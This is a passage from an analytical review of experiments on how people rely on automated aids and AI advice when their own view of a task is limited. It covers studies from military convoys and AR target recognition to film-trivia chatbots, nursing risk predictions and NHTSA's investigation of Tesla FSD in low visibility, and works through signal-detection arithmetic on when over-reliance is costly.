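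*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with a mouse, much like the lit area in the dark missile game. The square was the same for everyone, so visibility stayed constant while the experimenters varied whether people had a partner.

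Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The experimenters had actually scripted the marks, which covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of the experiment but missed five of the 24 in the last block.

People working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects, compared with 4.23 for those working alone. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and took about the same time, which fell from 19 seconds per picture to 11. They also gave similar ratings for how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered, as some participants in the life-support simulation had done.

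The statistical evidence is borderline. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference in detected defects, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.067 in a two-sided test. They had predicted the direction of the difference, so a one-sided test may be defensible. Each group had about 20 people, so the result still needs to be replicated.

The experiment also does not show that sharing responsibility was the cause. People working with the robot had checked 240 pictures without finding a defect it had missed, while people working alone had 24 defects to find in every block. After searching for an hour without finding anything, people have good reason to expect little from the next picture, and they might well search less attentively even if they felt entirely responsible.

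Research on pairs of human inspectors leaves the same doubt. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found loafing when the first inspector was highly reliable, but not when that inspector was only moderately reliable. People may even work harder to make up for a poor partner. This pattern suggests that people adjust their effort to how much they think is left to find, which may be reasonable.

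Shared responsibility is the most speculative explanation for the dark-screen results. The players also had the agent as a partner on the clear screen, so having a partner cannot by itself explain a change when the screen went dark. Darkness would have to make them feel less responsible, and the circuit-board experiment didn't test whether it does. Only the player can fire in the missile game, which should also make it harder to blame the agent.

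If loafing contributes, making people accountable for their own part should reduce it. Experimenters could tell some players that they would be scored separately on the bad aims they corrected and those they let through. These players should steer more in the dark than players who receive only a joint score. Since accountability might make anyone try harder, the experimenters would need to run the same comparison on a clear screen. Loafing would explain the effect of darkness only if the separate score made a bigger difference in the dark.

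## Do other experiments find the same effect?

In two US Army experiments, people who had less information about their surroundings accepted more of an automated agent's advice, and the difference was much larger than in the missile game. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which people led a simulated convoy. Some participants saw possible dangers only on their own route, while others also saw them on the detours the agent proposed. Those who saw less accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, and they made slightly more correct decisions overall.

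Other experiments on what people can see are harder to compare with the missile game because in some, the aid got worse along with the person's view, and in others, people had little choice about how much of the task to leave to the aid.

### Choosing a route with RoboLeader

Each participant rode in one vehicle of the convoy, with an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. A map showed the planned route, with icons for possible dangers and obstacles, such as dense fog or heavy traffic. In each of three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour at six points, and the participant could accept or reject each suggestion. A commander sent text messages saying whether a danger was real or had cleared. Participants also watched camera feeds for hostile targets and answered the commander's questions.

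RoboLeader's suggestions were right 12 times out of 18 in both experiments, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 12.

Sixty people completed each experiment, 20 at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, RoboLeader recommended a detour without giving a reason. At the middle level it gave its reasons, and at the highest it also reported the age of its information, such as one hour or six hours. The map showed dangers only on the planned route in the first experiment, and on both the planned route and the detour in the second.

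| RoboLeader's explanation | Dangers shown on | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own route | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| None | Both routes | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Reasons | Own route | 1.15 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Reasons | Both routes | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Reasons and age | Own route | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Reasons and age | Both routes | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

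(When comparing the experiments, Wright and colleagues give lower averages for right advice rejected by people who saw only their own route: 0.75, 0.93 and 0.34. The gap between the experiments is large with either set of figures.)

Across both kinds of decision, when RoboLeader gave no explanation, people who saw only their own route accepted 80% of its advice, and people who saw both routes accepted 51%. The shares were 67% and 51% when RoboLeader gave reasons, and 77% and 58% when it also gave the age of its information.

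People who saw both routes rejected correct advice significantly more often at every level of explanation. They also accepted incorrect advice less often, but this difference was clear only when RoboLeader gave no explanation.

### More information, but no better at spotting bad advice

Wright and colleagues measured complacency by how often people accepted wrong advice. By that measure, seeing both routes made people much less complacent when RoboLeader gave no reasons. But someone who rejects nearly all advice will also reject most of the wrong advice, and Wright and colleagues concede that the low number of wrong acceptances is "not particularly informative on its own".

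Signal detection theory can separate people's readiness to reject advice from their skill at telling good advice from bad. If we treat a wrong suggestion as the signal, then

d' = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without an explanation, people who saw only their own route rejected 46% of the wrong advice and 7% of the right advice, which gives a d' of about 1.4. People who saw both routes rejected 83% and 31%, for a d' of about 1.5. They were far readier to reject RoboLeader's advice but hardly better at knowing when to do so.

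When RoboLeader gave only its reasons, d' was about 2.2 for people who saw only their own route and 1.5 for people who saw both. When it also gave the age of the information, d' was about 1.7 and 1.3. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they help explain why the extra information didn't improve people's scores. With reasons alone, the group that saw both routes did significantly worse than the group that saw only their own.

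Trust differed in the same direction as in the missile game. On a scale from 12 to 84, people who saw only their own route gave RoboLeader higher average trust ratings than people who saw more, at every level of explanation. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, for example, the averages were 58.6 and 51.0. The difference was small and not significant when RoboLeader gave reasons without saying how old they were.

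Differences in workload probably don't explain these results. Participants in the two experiments reported similar workloads and spotted similar numbers of hostile targets. Unlike the missile game, the simulation also paused while participants decided whether to accept a detour, so they could think about it without neglecting the cameras.

### Seeing more, or seeing more bad news

The extra icons marked possible dangers on the detour, so the additional information was largely reasons not to take it. Wright and colleagues raise a version of this problem, citing research by the psychologist Eldar Shafir suggesting that when people are deciding whether to reject an option, having more information about it makes them more likely to reject it.

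People might therefore have accepted fewer detours because of what the icons showed, not because they could see more of the task. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing additional dangers on the planned route instead. People should still accept fewer detours if simply seeing more makes them less reliant, but should accept more if they are responding to the content of the information.

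The comparison is also between two separate experiments. Wright and colleagues randomly assigned people to a level of explanation, but not to the map with less or more information. The two groups differed before they used RoboLeader. On a test of comparing rotated cubes, the people who would see both routes averaged 0.52, against 0.61 for the others, a difference of about three standard errors. The group that would see both routes also scored lower on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes toward automation (36.8 against 39.9, on a scale from 16 to 80).

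RoboLeader's messages also differed between the experiments. When it gave reasons in the second experiment, it described the dangers on both routes and the weight it gave each one. The messages were the same in both experiments only when RoboLeader gave no reasons, which is also when people's acceptance of wrong advice differed most.

Some of the wrong acceptances may not have been lapses. Wright and colleagues told participants in the first experiment that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. Someone who believed this could reasonably accept an unnecessary detour, since it would do the convoy no harm, but the scoring still counted that as a mistake.

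However, the commander's messages contained the information people needed to reject the bad suggestions, and 12 of the 60 participants in that experiment made all 18 decisions correctly. At least some of the others must have missed or ignored useful information. The experimenters would have needed to record which messages people read before accepting a suggestion to find out how much of this was neglect.

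### What RoboLeader's reasons changed

Among people who saw only their own route, giving reasons reduced the average number of wrong suggestions they accepted from 3.25 to 1.15. Eight people in that experiment accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reasons. The reasons did not make people significantly more likely to reject good advice.

This is probably because people who were given the reasons knew what to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour to avoid a danger the commander had already reported as cleared, a participant who knew the reason could notice the conflict.

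But when RoboLeader also reported the age of its information, wrong acceptances rose again, to 2.65. Wright and colleagues had predicted a rise because they expected the extra detail to overwhelm people, but the workload ratings give this explanation little support. Average workload was slightly lower when RoboLeader reported the age, and the average frustration rating fell from 48.5 to 34.0 out of 100.

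Their other explanation is more convincing. They hadn't told participants how to use the age of the information, so people may not have known whether information from four hours ago was still good. Trust rose from 54.4 to 61.6, so seeing the age could also have made RoboLeader seem better informed, though the experiment didn't test this.

For people who saw both routes, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference to how often they accepted wrong advice. They already accepted little of it. Their more common mistake was rejecting good advice, and the reasons didn't correct that either.

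Wright and colleagues also treated fast decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but the times are hard to interpret. In the first experiment, people who were given reasons, but not told how old those reasons were, took about 6.1 seconds when they accepted wrong advice, compared with 8.0 seconds for people given no reasons. But the group given reasons also made far fewer mistakes.

In Wright and colleagues' data, when RoboLeader gave no reasons, people took significantly longer to decide on its wrong suggestions if they saw both routes, averaging 11.1 seconds rather than 7.6. The difference loses significance only when correct and incorrect decisions are analysed separately, which leaves fewer people in each comparison. Yet Wright and colleagues suggest at one point that seeing both routes may have encouraged complacency in this condition, because people did not take longer to decide.

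Surprisingly, people in the second experiment who scored higher on the questionnaire about complacent attitudes rejected more of RoboLeader's good advice and rated it lower for trust and usability. They also did worse overall, so a high score seems to have been a sign of using the agent badly, not simply of relying on it too much.

### Recognising soldiers at a distance

A virtual-reality experiment on recognising targets is closer to the case of the lookout in fog, because distance made the targets harder to see. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. In each trial, a virtual soldier walked toward the participant along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the soldier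 was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

Gardony and colleagues varied how clearly the camouflage identified a soldier as friend or enemy. Some patterns were entirely friendly or entirely enemy, and others mixed the two in proportions as close as 51% to 49%.

In every trial, a box outlined the approaching soldier. In two of the three blocks, the aid also showed its estimate of how likely the soldier was to be an enemy, by filling either a horizontal bar or some of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second.

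With unmixed camouflage and only the box, participants were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training, which teaches soldiers to avoid firing on their own side. A soldier reluctant to call someone an enemy will do so mainly when the evidence is strong.

The table shows how often each answer was wrong when the camouflage was unmixed.

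| Display | Near, "enemy" | Near, "friendly" | Far, "enemy" | Far, "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When the aid gave an estimate, the difference between the two answers remained for near targets but disappeared for far ones. Gardony and colleagues infer that the soldiers trusted their own eyes at close range but relied more on the aid when the target was hard to see.

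This is what the theory of the ideal lookout predicts, but the evidence is indirect because Gardony and colleagues did not report how often participants' answers matched the estimate on the screen. The moving display might have made soldiers less cautious about answering "enemy" by distracting or confusing them, even if they did not follow its estimate.

The change is also uncertain. With the box alone, the gap between the two answers for far targets was 19 percentage points, and with the bar it was zero. If we treat these gaps as independent and estimate their standard errors from the published intervals, the change is only about 1.4 standard errors. (The interval printed for far "enemy" answers with the bar, 1% to 22%, can't be right, because it doesn't include the estimate of 39%.)

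If the soldiers did rely on the aid more, doing so doesn't seem to have helped them. The difference between the answers disappeared because "enemy" answers became less accurate, while "friendly" answers hardly changed. Across the whole experiment, Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that the estimates affected the error rate.

The aid also became more accurate and more certain as the target approached, so it was probably at its worst when the soldiers could see least. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, often without waiting for a better view or estimate. A programming error added a variable delay of about a second to far trials, so Gardony and colleagues left response times out of their analysis.

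A cleaner version of the experiment would keep the estimate equally accurate at both distances and make it wrong on some trials with unmixed camouflage. The experimenters could then count how often soldiers followed the estimate when it contradicted what they could see.

Other experiments that made pictures harder to judge gave mixed results. People relied more on advice in the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, but in *Leaving money on the table* they apparently relied too little on the aid.

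### Watching gauges in the middle of the screen

If people check automation less when they see less of a task, putting the automated part in full view might make them check it more. In the first 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the steering task was in the centre of the screen and the automated gauges were to one side. Participants might have missed failures simply because they had to look away from the steering task to see them.

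Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the same combination of steering, fuel management and monitoring. For six of them, the automated routine caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions. For the other six, its reliability alternated between the two levels used in the 1993 study.

People still monitored the automated routine poorly when its reliability was constant and better when it varied, as they had when the gauges were at the side. Duley and colleagues (1997) went further and superimposed the automated display on the manual task, but people were still complacent.

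Singh and colleagues found no evidence that people who monitored well did worse on their other tasks. This bears on Moray and Inagaki's objection that people who miss failures may just be dividing their time sensibly. If one group could catch more failures without steering or managing fuel any worse, the other group probably could have too. But with only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in performance on those other tasks.

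The small groups also weaken the experiment's evidence about location. All twelve participants had the central display, so the comparison with gauges at the side depends on earlier experiments. Moving the gauges to the center may have helped somewhat without solving the problem.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes another experiment that moved a display while pilots were using automation, but it tested how the display's position affected performance. Eleven pilots steered, monitored systems and acquired targets. When the target task was automated, its display moved closer to the monitoring display, farther from it, or to a neutral position. The researchers expected pilots to do best when the two displays were close together, but the results did not confirm this. Pilots did steer more accurately and respond faster in the monitoring task when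 the target task was automated.

These experiments changed where information appeared, but people could still see it. They show that people can neglect an automated task even when nothing blocks their view.

### Fog during automated driving

In *Are you in the loop?*, Louw and Merat (2017) used fog to obscure the road in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. Some drivers saw light fog, and others saw an opaque screen of heavy fog. Some of the drivers in heavy fog also did a visual task on the screen. The fog then lifted, and an alert drew drivers' attention to a possible collision.

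Drivers looked around more when heavy fog blocked their view of the road, unless a visual task kept their eyes on a screen. After the fog lifted and the alert sounded, all groups looked at the road in similar ways, so hiding the road had no lasting effect on where drivers looked.

The result is only loosely comparable with the missile game. Players in the dark could take over the crosshair at any time, whereas the fog experiment was designed to study drivers' attention during automation and as they approached a hazard. Looking around in fog could mean that drivers were searching for information or had nothing useful to look at. We can't tell from gaze patterns whether they would have handed over more of the driving in poor visibility if they had been given the choice.

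A direct test would let drivers switch the automation on or off at any time, in clear weather and in fog, with sensors that work equally well in both. Comparing their choices with how well they drive alone in the same fog would show whether any extra reliance was excessive.

### Pilots with missing information

Pilots may also lack information because the automation lacks it. *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation* (Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of pilots using a system that collected flight information and suggested plans. The researchers varied the quality of the information and "automation visibility", meaning how well pilots could see the system's state and outputs, which is closer to transparency than to visibility of the task environment. *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility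 in Information Automation* (2015), apparently about the same study, describes the participants as air transport pilots.

The pilots struggled to detect poor information even when the system showed them the most about itself. When information was missing and they reported a high workload, they tended to choose the system's top suggestion even though it wasn't the best plan. Dorneich and colleagues call this over-trust.

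Here the extra reliance led to worse decisions, but the poor information had also made the automation's suggestions worse and harder for pilots to judge. The ideal lookout's reason for following the radar in fog doesn't apply to a system that has lost the same information as its user.

Poor information lowered the pilots' trust, as it should have, but showing them more of the automation offset the drop. Pilots could therefore become more trusting without getting much better at finding the problem.

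The table shows these results alongside those from the missile game. For experiments that compared a restricted view with a fuller one, it shows the effects of the restricted view.

| Experiment | What people couldn't see, or what changed | Did the aid stay the same? | Reliance | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daronnat, darkness | Most of the screen | Yes | Slightly higher, perhaps by chance | Fewer missiles destroyed |
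| Daronnat, top half hidden | Missiles in the upper half | Yes | Slightly lower, perhaps by chance | Slightly more missiles destroyed, perhaps through practice |
| Wright and colleagues, no reasons | Dangers on the detour | Yes | Higher (80% of advice accepted, against 51%) | No clear difference |
| Wright and colleagues, reasons | Dangers on the detour | Equally reliable, but with different messages | Higher (67% against 51%) | Better |
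| Wright and colleagues, reasons and age | Dangers on the detour | Equally reliable, but with different messages | Higher (77% against 58%) | No clear difference |
| Gardony and colleagues | Details of distant soldiers | No, it improved as they approached | Possibly higher, inferred from errors | More errors at a distance, with no clear benefit from the aid |
| *Leaving money on the table* | Nothing hidden, but a harder detection task | Compared at several levels of reliability | Apparently too low | Further below the ideal |
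| Singh and colleagues | Nothing hidden; gauges moved to the centre | Yes, for the constant group | Monitoring still poor | Failures still missed |
| Louw and Merat | The road, during automated driving | Car kept driving itself | Not measured | Similar gaze once the fog lifted |
| Dorneich and colleagues | Information missing from the system | No, its suggestions got worse | Pilots under high workload took the top suggestion | Poorer choice of plan |

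## When does the extra reliance make the joint result worse?

In the US Army experiments, people who saw fewer dangers accepted more of RoboLeader's advice and scored at least as well. The pilots who took a flight system's top suggestion when information was missing chose worse plans. Extra reliance in poor visibility can therefore be harmless or harmful. We can't tell which from a fall in the joint score, because a pair will usually do worse with a poor view however well the person uses the aid.

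### What the fog costs and what the person costs

We can separate the two by comparing the actual score with the best score anyone could reach with the same aid and the same view. If we call the difference the shortfall, then

fall in joint score = (best score in clear view − best score in poor view) + (shortfall in poor view − shortfall in clear view)

The difference between the best scores measures the pair's loss from the person seeing less, and the change in the shortfall measures its loss from the person using the aid less well, by relying on it too much, too little or in the wrong cases.

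With the 80% radar, the ship's lookout could at best be right 89% of the time in clear view and 80% in fog. A lookout who makes ideal decisions in clear view and copies the radar in fog would lose nine percentage points, all because of the fog. One who keeps overriding the radar in fog as readily as in clear weather would fall to 73%, losing nine points to the fog and another seven by relying too little on the radar.

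If there is only a light mist, the lookout's sensitivity (d') drops from 2 to 1.5, and the best possible score is about 85%. A lookout who copies the radar scores 80%, the same as the one in thick fog, but the mist accounts for only four of the nine lost points and over-reliance for the other five.

| Lookout's view (d') | Lookout alone | Best possible with the radar | Cost of always following the radar |
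|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fog) | 60% | 80% | Almost nothing |
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 1.4 points |
| 1.5 (light mist) | 77% | 85% | 4.9 points |
| 2 (clear) | 84% | 89% | 8.8 points |
| 3 (very clear) | 93% | 95% | 15 points |

Over-reliance does the most harm when the person can still see well enough to correct the aid. Handing everything over to the aid is therefore more worrying when visibility is slightly reduced than when the person can see very little.

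Nobody can split the lower recall in the dark missile game this way, because the best score a player could have reached on the dark screen is unknown.

The figures in the table also count both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a missed boat does ten units of harm and a false report does one. Over 100 cases, half of them with a boat, a lookout who always follows the radar misses ten boats and makes ten false reports, for a total of 110 units in any weather. The ideal lookout keeps the harm to about 28 units in clear view and 50 in fog, mostly by acting as if a boat might be there when the radar shows none. Copying the radar in fog therefore does about 60 more units of harm, although it barely lowers accuracy. So when one mistake is much worse than the other, always following a good aid can be harmful even when the lookout can't see.

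### When following is expensive

The cost of always following an aid depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose the aid is right in a fraction r of cases. A person who sometimes overrides it corrects a fraction c of its errors and spoils a fraction w of its right answers. If they stop overriding it, the joint score falls by

(1 − r) × c − r × w

For the lookout in clear view, the net benefit of overriding is 0.2 × 0.62 − 0.8 × 0.045, or about 0.088. In fog, both terms are about 0.001, so the net benefit is close to zero. If it is negative, overriding does more harm than good, and the joint result improves when the person stops.

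According to the formula, extra reliance does more harm when people ignore good information of their own, because they give up a large c, and when the aid is often wrong. The harm can differ between two aids with the same r, because people catch more of the errors that fall on cases they find easy. If the conditions that obscure the person's view also obscure the aid's, r falls just when the person is most inclined to rely on the aid.

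### Film questions and a chatbot that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people give up answers they could have reached. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost every question wrong because the researchers had chosen questions it would struggle with.

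When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people who had it. People with the AI also declined to answer far less often, leaving 6% of questions unanswered in the first experiment, compared with 36% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, confidence without stakes averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

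People got fewer questions right with the AI's advice, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the advice must have led them to answer wrongly some questions they would have got right on their own. If it had only led them to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have made more mistakes but got just as many right.

It is less clear whether these people were careless. The researchers argue that the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants may not have known that. It is reasonable to expect a chatbot to know something about a popular film, and the more advanced models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone who vaguely remembers a film and thinks the AI is probably right should follow its answer. By the standard of warranted reliance, the participants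 relied on the AI too much, but their mistake was believing it was more reliable than it was.

The experiments with payments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In the third experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder beside every question. Those with access to the AI then consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered 16% correctly instead of 11%. The payments didn't improve the advice or anyone's memory of the films, so some people had apparently been ignoring what they already knew.

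They could also have looked up the answers elsewhere, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. But in that experiment and the next, payments made no difference to accuracy among people without the AI, who had at least as much reason to look things up.

Payments recovered only part of the loss. People without the AI still got 27% right in the third experiment. Based on the average shares of right, wrong and skipped answers, a participant playing for money would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

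These experiments show that people who know only a little about a task can still do much worse if they abandon that knowledge. However, the experiments don't vary what people can see, and an aid that is almost always wrong is an extreme case.

### A robot that guesses

When people have no way to find out how good an aid is, they may also follow one that performs worse than they do. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

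The robot randomly agreed with the participant's first answer half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct. It told participants that it could be wrong, and they didn't find out during the task whether their answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 135 people gave correct first answers 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3% of the time and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's summary, reports a fall from roughly 70% to 50%, but this applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over all trials in the first experiment must have been about 63%.

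People were somewhat selective about which answers they reversed when the robot disagreed. They tended to reverse the ones they were less sure of. The figures from the first experiment also imply that they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, assuming first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. But many more of their first answers were right than wrong, so out of every 100 disagreements, they corrected about 20 errors and made about 38 new ones.

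(The figures from the second experiment are harder to reconcile. With 65% of first answers right and 67% reversed, accuracy could fall to 41.3% only if people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones, while Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.)

Holbrook and colleagues see a strong disposition to overtrust unreliable AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. This is possible in principle, because two parties whose errors are unrelated will disagree on half of a series of two-way choices only if at least one of them is guessing. But each person had just 12 trials, too few for almost anyone to distinguish this robot from one that was right 80% of the time. The robot they had would typically have disagreed six times. The more accurate robot would disagree with someone who was right 72% of the time on 4.4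 trials out of 12 on average, and on six or more about a quarter of the time.

Participants in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Given that belief, it made sense for them to reverse many of their answers. But the belief was false and hurt their performance, and nothing in the task would have corrected it. A player in the dark missile game who can't see many of the agent's results has a milder form of the same problem.

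### Why a weaker aid can still help

An aid can be useful without being better than the person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

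On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The pair outperformed both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

This seems to contradict the robot experiments, in which an aid worse than the person did harm. The likely difference is whether people could tell when to ignore the aid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

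| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Effect of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 17 points worse |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 points better |

Identifying birds is like the lookout's task in clear weather, and spotting fake hotel reviews is like the same task in fog. A person who knows birds can catch many of the AI's errors, so handing over the task would make the joint result much worse. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one does slightly better by copying the AI every time.

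In the experiments where the AI was stronger than the person, people would on average have done better by following it completely, which counts against treating extra reliance as the main danger. The experiments weren't about visibility, and the tasks on which the AI was stronger probably differed from the others in many ways. But poor visibility tends to make the aid stronger than the person on tasks where the person would otherwise be stronger.

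A later analysis of generative AI by the same researchers found a similar overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate is based on much less data, because only 171 of the results included a score for the AI working alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they consider this a sanity check, not a formal test of the agents' accuracy.

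The newer data offer less support for the benefit of a weaker aid. In the 2026 analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that this comparison can't show that dividing the task caused the better results.

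### Mistakes the person would have caught

The harm from extra reliance depends less on how often an aid is wrong than on whether the person using it could have noticed. Suppose a person working alone gets 84 cases out of 100 right and an aid gets 80 right. If the aid's 20 errors include all 16 cases that the person gets wrong, the person could catch only four of the errors, and even perfect judgment about which answer to accept would give only 84 correct answers. If all 20 errors fall on cases the person gets right, perfect judgment could give 100. Always following the aid gives 80 correct answers in both situations, which is four below the best possible result in the first and 20 below it in the second.

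Nurses seem to have been in the situation where extra reliance does more harm. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested AI tools for identifying patients about to need emergency care in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, and summarise the results in an essay, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

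The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone. On paper this made the two good partners, because each could have covered for the other. But when the predictions were most misleading, the participants performed 96% to 120% worse than without AI. When the predictions were most accurate, they performed 53% to 67% better. (A drop of more than 100% is possible if the score is the gap between concern for emergency patients and concern for the others, which it presumably is. At 100% the gap disappears, and beyond that people worry more about the wrong patients.)

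Adding notes about the vital signs to the prediction made no significant difference. People who could see the evidence, with the relevant parts highlighted, still followed a prediction that contradicted it.

Morey and colleagues say that participants didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that neither a lack of effort nor a conscious decision to hand over the judgement explains the results. This fits the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings but failed to take them in. However, people who had stopped examining the vital signs would also miss wrong predictions, so a record of what participants looked at would be better evidence.

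Hiding part of a task changes which errors a person can catch. On the dark missile screen, a player is unlikely to notice a missile that the agent has ignored on the far side, but can see when the crosshair is badly placed beside a missile in the lit area. Extra reliance on the agent may therefore do no harm on the far side, but it leads to a missed missile when the player leaves the visible bad aim uncorrected.

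### When the aid loses sight too

Unlike the aiming agent in the missile game, an aid that depends on cameras can perform worse when visibility is poor. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), for example, steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. Glare, fog and dust can therefore impair the driver's view and the system's at the same time.

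The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in such conditions in October 2024, starting from four reports. In March 2026 it published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* and moved to a more thorough stage called an engineering analysis. The opening document for that stage has the same title and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

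NHTSA had counted nine crashes by then, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian.

The investigation centres on what Tesla calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

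A driver who hears no warning may conclude that the cameras are working. This is reliance in the narrow sense used in alarm research, and it is dangerous when the alarm fails in the conditions it is meant to detect. NHTSA wrote in a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

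The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026, with no recall reported. Tesla had asked for more time to answer eight of the letter's questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline from 12 August to 23 September. Jalopnik notes that an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

NHTSA's investigation shows that an aid can get worse in poor visibility without its user finding out. But we can't tell from nine crashes whether drivers rely on FSD more when they see less, or how risky FSD is in fog compared with driving by hand. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not in each kind of weather, so those figures alone won't give a crash rate for fog. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

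### Why a steady laboratory aid can mislead

To estimate how much this matters, suppose the lookout's aid uses a camera instead of radar, so haze can affect both the lookout and the aid. If haze lowers the lookout's d' from 2 to 1, they would be right 69% of the time alone. If the aid stays 80% reliable, the best possible joint score is about 81%, and copying the aid scores 1.4 points lower. If the haze also reduces the aid's reliability to 60%, the best possible joint score is about 71%, and copying the aid scores more than ten points lower.

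| | Clear view | Haze, aid unaffected | Haze, aid impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone is right | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Lookout alone is right | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Ideal lookout follows the aid | 84% | 94% | 68% |
| Best possible score together | 89% | 81% | 71% |
| Cost of always following the aid | 8.8 points | 1.4 points | More than 10 points |

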